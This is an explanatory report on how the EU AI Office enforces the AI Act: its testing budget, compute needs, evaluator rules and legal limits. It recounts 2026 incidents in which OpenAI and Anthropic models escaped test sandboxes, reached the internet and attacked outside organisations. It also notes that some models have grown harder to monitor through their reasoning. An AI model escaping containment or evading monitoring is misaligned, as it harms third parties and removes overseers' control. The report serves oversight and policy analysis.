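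The Commission buys in some expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots. Five covered particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society.

The sixth lot was for software to test AI agents. The lots average €1.5 million each, which is enough to develop a set of tests and keep it up to date for a while, but not to build a large laboratory.

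How much computing the Office needs depends on the kind of access it gets. When it tests a model through an API, the model runs on the provider's computers. If the Office obtained the weights, it would need its own. A model with a trillion weights that take up one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory on each chip, merely loading it would take

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips.

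The Commission could easily afford 13 chips, though it would need many more to run thousands of long agent tests. Security would be the harder problem, because anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. A company might reasonably refuse to send its weights to Brussels, and might instead offer the Office a room and a computer on its own premises.

ENISA also supports the Commission. Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, some months before the Commission could compel companies to provide it. The secure platform that ENISA is to build with the JRC and the standing capacity planned for 2027 should add to these resources.

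### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office's first difficult cases were two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox during a test. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

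The Commission first used its new powers a few weeks after these incidents, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October Virkkunen said the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

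OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model for compliance if the answers to a formal request are insufficient, but an insufficient voluntary reply does not give it that right.

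The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that this method had become less reliable for Astra, and released the model anyway.

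By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, and it had not announced an evaluation of either company's models under Article 92. Documents and logs are probably better evidence for these cases, which mainly concern what happened during particular tests in the summer. Testing a current model would show how it behaves now, after the companies have had months to change their safeguards.

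### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used only for scientific research. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

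One reply is that the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If customers could already use that model, the exclusion would not protect further tests of it, though it would still protect tests of an unreleased model.

Another reply is that an agent that breaks into a real company is being tested in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover under the last sentence of Article 2(8). This argument seems weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models inside the laboratory.

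The Commission could also leave the tests aside and look at how the companies manage risk. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that already sells a model with systemic risk must assess that model's dangers, and an escape by a closely related model is relevant evidence. Some duties also begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the training threshold, and it may learn this during training.

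The text supports the companies' position on testing unreleased models and the Commission's on models already on sale. Virkkunen was more confident, saying in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

The outcome also affects the EU's own testing. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not explicitly give it this power, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) suggests that it cannot. If the companies' reading is right, the Office might be unable to demand access until a model is on the market. By then many people would already be using the model, and if its weights had been openly released, anyone could have copied them.

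### Rating outside evaluators

Providers can hire outside evaluators, and under the code of practice those with the most capable models are expected to involve them. The AI Office wants to ensure that these evaluators are competent and independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The system would score evaluators on their expertise and on their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

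Outside evaluators let a small Office draw on far more expertise than it could employ. One group might specialise in biology and another in hacking, and several could work at the same time. The Office could then concentrate on checking their methods and reading their results.

The obvious weakness is that evaluators can depend financially on the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one AI company could go out of business if it wrote a harsh report, so it would be tempted to soften its findings. A score for financial independence would reveal this dependence but not remove the temptation. Strict rules might also disqualify most of the people who know how to do the work, because the field is small.

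The workshop participants generally liked the proposal, but they raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. Their approval is not very strong evidence, because the Office picked them for their experience in evaluating models, so many could expect to be scored under the system themselves. The Office had good reason to ask them, since few other people know the subject, but it will need other opinions before it settles the criteria.

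The Commission could avoid some of these conflicts by appointing the experts itself, which Article 92 allows. The provider would then have no say in who tests its model or whether the tester gets more work. But the Commission can appoint experts this way only if it opens an evaluation, while a provider can bring in outside testers for every new model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period and has much the same access as an employee to unreleased models, internal systems, documents and staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop on this approach in January 2027. It cites proposals by the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter on the subject, and by GovAI, a research institute. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing the EU's own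 safety teams inside the leading companies.

Evaluators embedded in a company for months can see things that short tests of a finished model miss, such as how the model changes during training, which tests the company dropped and how staff reacted to a warning. They might also have noticed the summer's containment failures sooner, or at least checked the companies' accounts of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Days earlier, according to Martino Lena, the company released Mythos 5.1 without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access. Voluntary access evidently depends on what suits a company at the time, which is an argument for a legal right of access.

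It is doubtful that the EU currently has that right. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model for a set period, but does not mention working in a company's offices or talking to its staff. The exclusion for research could also apply to the unreleased models that embedded evaluators most want to see. Hungary's plan would therefore probably need the companies' consent or a change in the law.

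Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share its view of the risks. The AI Office plans to discuss rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, presumably to stop them moving straight into jobs at the company. The workshop is also due to consider when a provider may delay or black out parts of a report. One idea is to at least mark what is missing and state whether it affects the conclusions. Without such a rule, embedded evaluators could know more than anyone else outside the company but be unable to tell the public.

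### Whose definition of safe?

Martino Lena accepts that regulators need access but doubts that it is enough, because providers make many judgements that look like technical details. One example is how OpenAI scored refusals when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 50 and refuses the other 30. Its score is

20 ÷ 100 = 20% if refusals count as failures, or

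(20 + 30) ÷ 100 = 50% if they count as successes.

OpenAI counted refusals as successes and disclosed that it did so. This is the cautious choice, because a model that refuses may well have been able to do the task. But another company could count refusals differently, and a reader who compared the two scores would misjudge which model was more dangerous. Better testing also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

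Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers have to make such choices. Each provider would state what it chose at each point and why. The Office could compare providers and question the outliers, but it would not dictate their choices.

The list would cost little and would help every kind of evaluator. But companies could fill it in with vague explanations, and the Office would still have to check whether the explanations were true, sometimes by rerunning a test.

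### More testing by the EU itself

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which all work on AI policy or safety, sent an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked for EU capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, such as evaluation results and the amount of computing used, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on these declarations. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

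An in-house team does not depend on AI companies for income and can keep confidential material within the Commission. It can also use the same tests on every provider's models, which makes the results easier to compare. The Commission would also learn enough about testing to notice when a contractor or provider was misleading it.

The main objection is that the Commission could not keep up with AI companies. They pay far more than the civil service, and they release new models every few months, so the Office might finish a thorough evaluation just as the provider replaced the model. The Office could not duplicate every test with 36 people, or even with 140.

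The letter's signatories asked for verification, which is a more modest task. The Office could rerun a small, unpredictable share of a provider's tests, much as safeguards inspectors remeasure samples from a nuclear plant. If a provider reported 200 results, 10 of them false, and the Office repeated 10 tests at random, it would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one false result. Repeating 30 would raise this to about 81%. A provider that expected such checks would have good reason to report honestly.

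OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain their own models during tests in the summer, although they have far more experience with those models than the Commission does. An EU laboratory that tested agents for hacking skills could have the same kind of accident, and the Commission would be answerable for the damage. The team could start with tests that need no dangerous tools. It could also run agents in the provider's sandbox, but it would then depend on the provider to contain them.

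A new EU institute would be the most ambitious option. If it were separate from the Commission, the people who measured a model would not work for the institution that fines its maker. It could also offer higher salaries than the Commission and invite countries outside the EU to join. But it would need a legal basis, a budget and a site, and the governments would probably argue over all three while models kept improving. National institutes already compete for the same experts. Designating an existing laboratory under Article 84 would be quicker, though the laboratory would keep its current owner's pay scales and priorities.

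People who propose new AI institutions often cite older ones in physics. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that very powerful AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The agency is a model for inspection, and CERN is a model for shared research. Euratom has tried both, with its inspectors at La Hague and its reactor at Petten.
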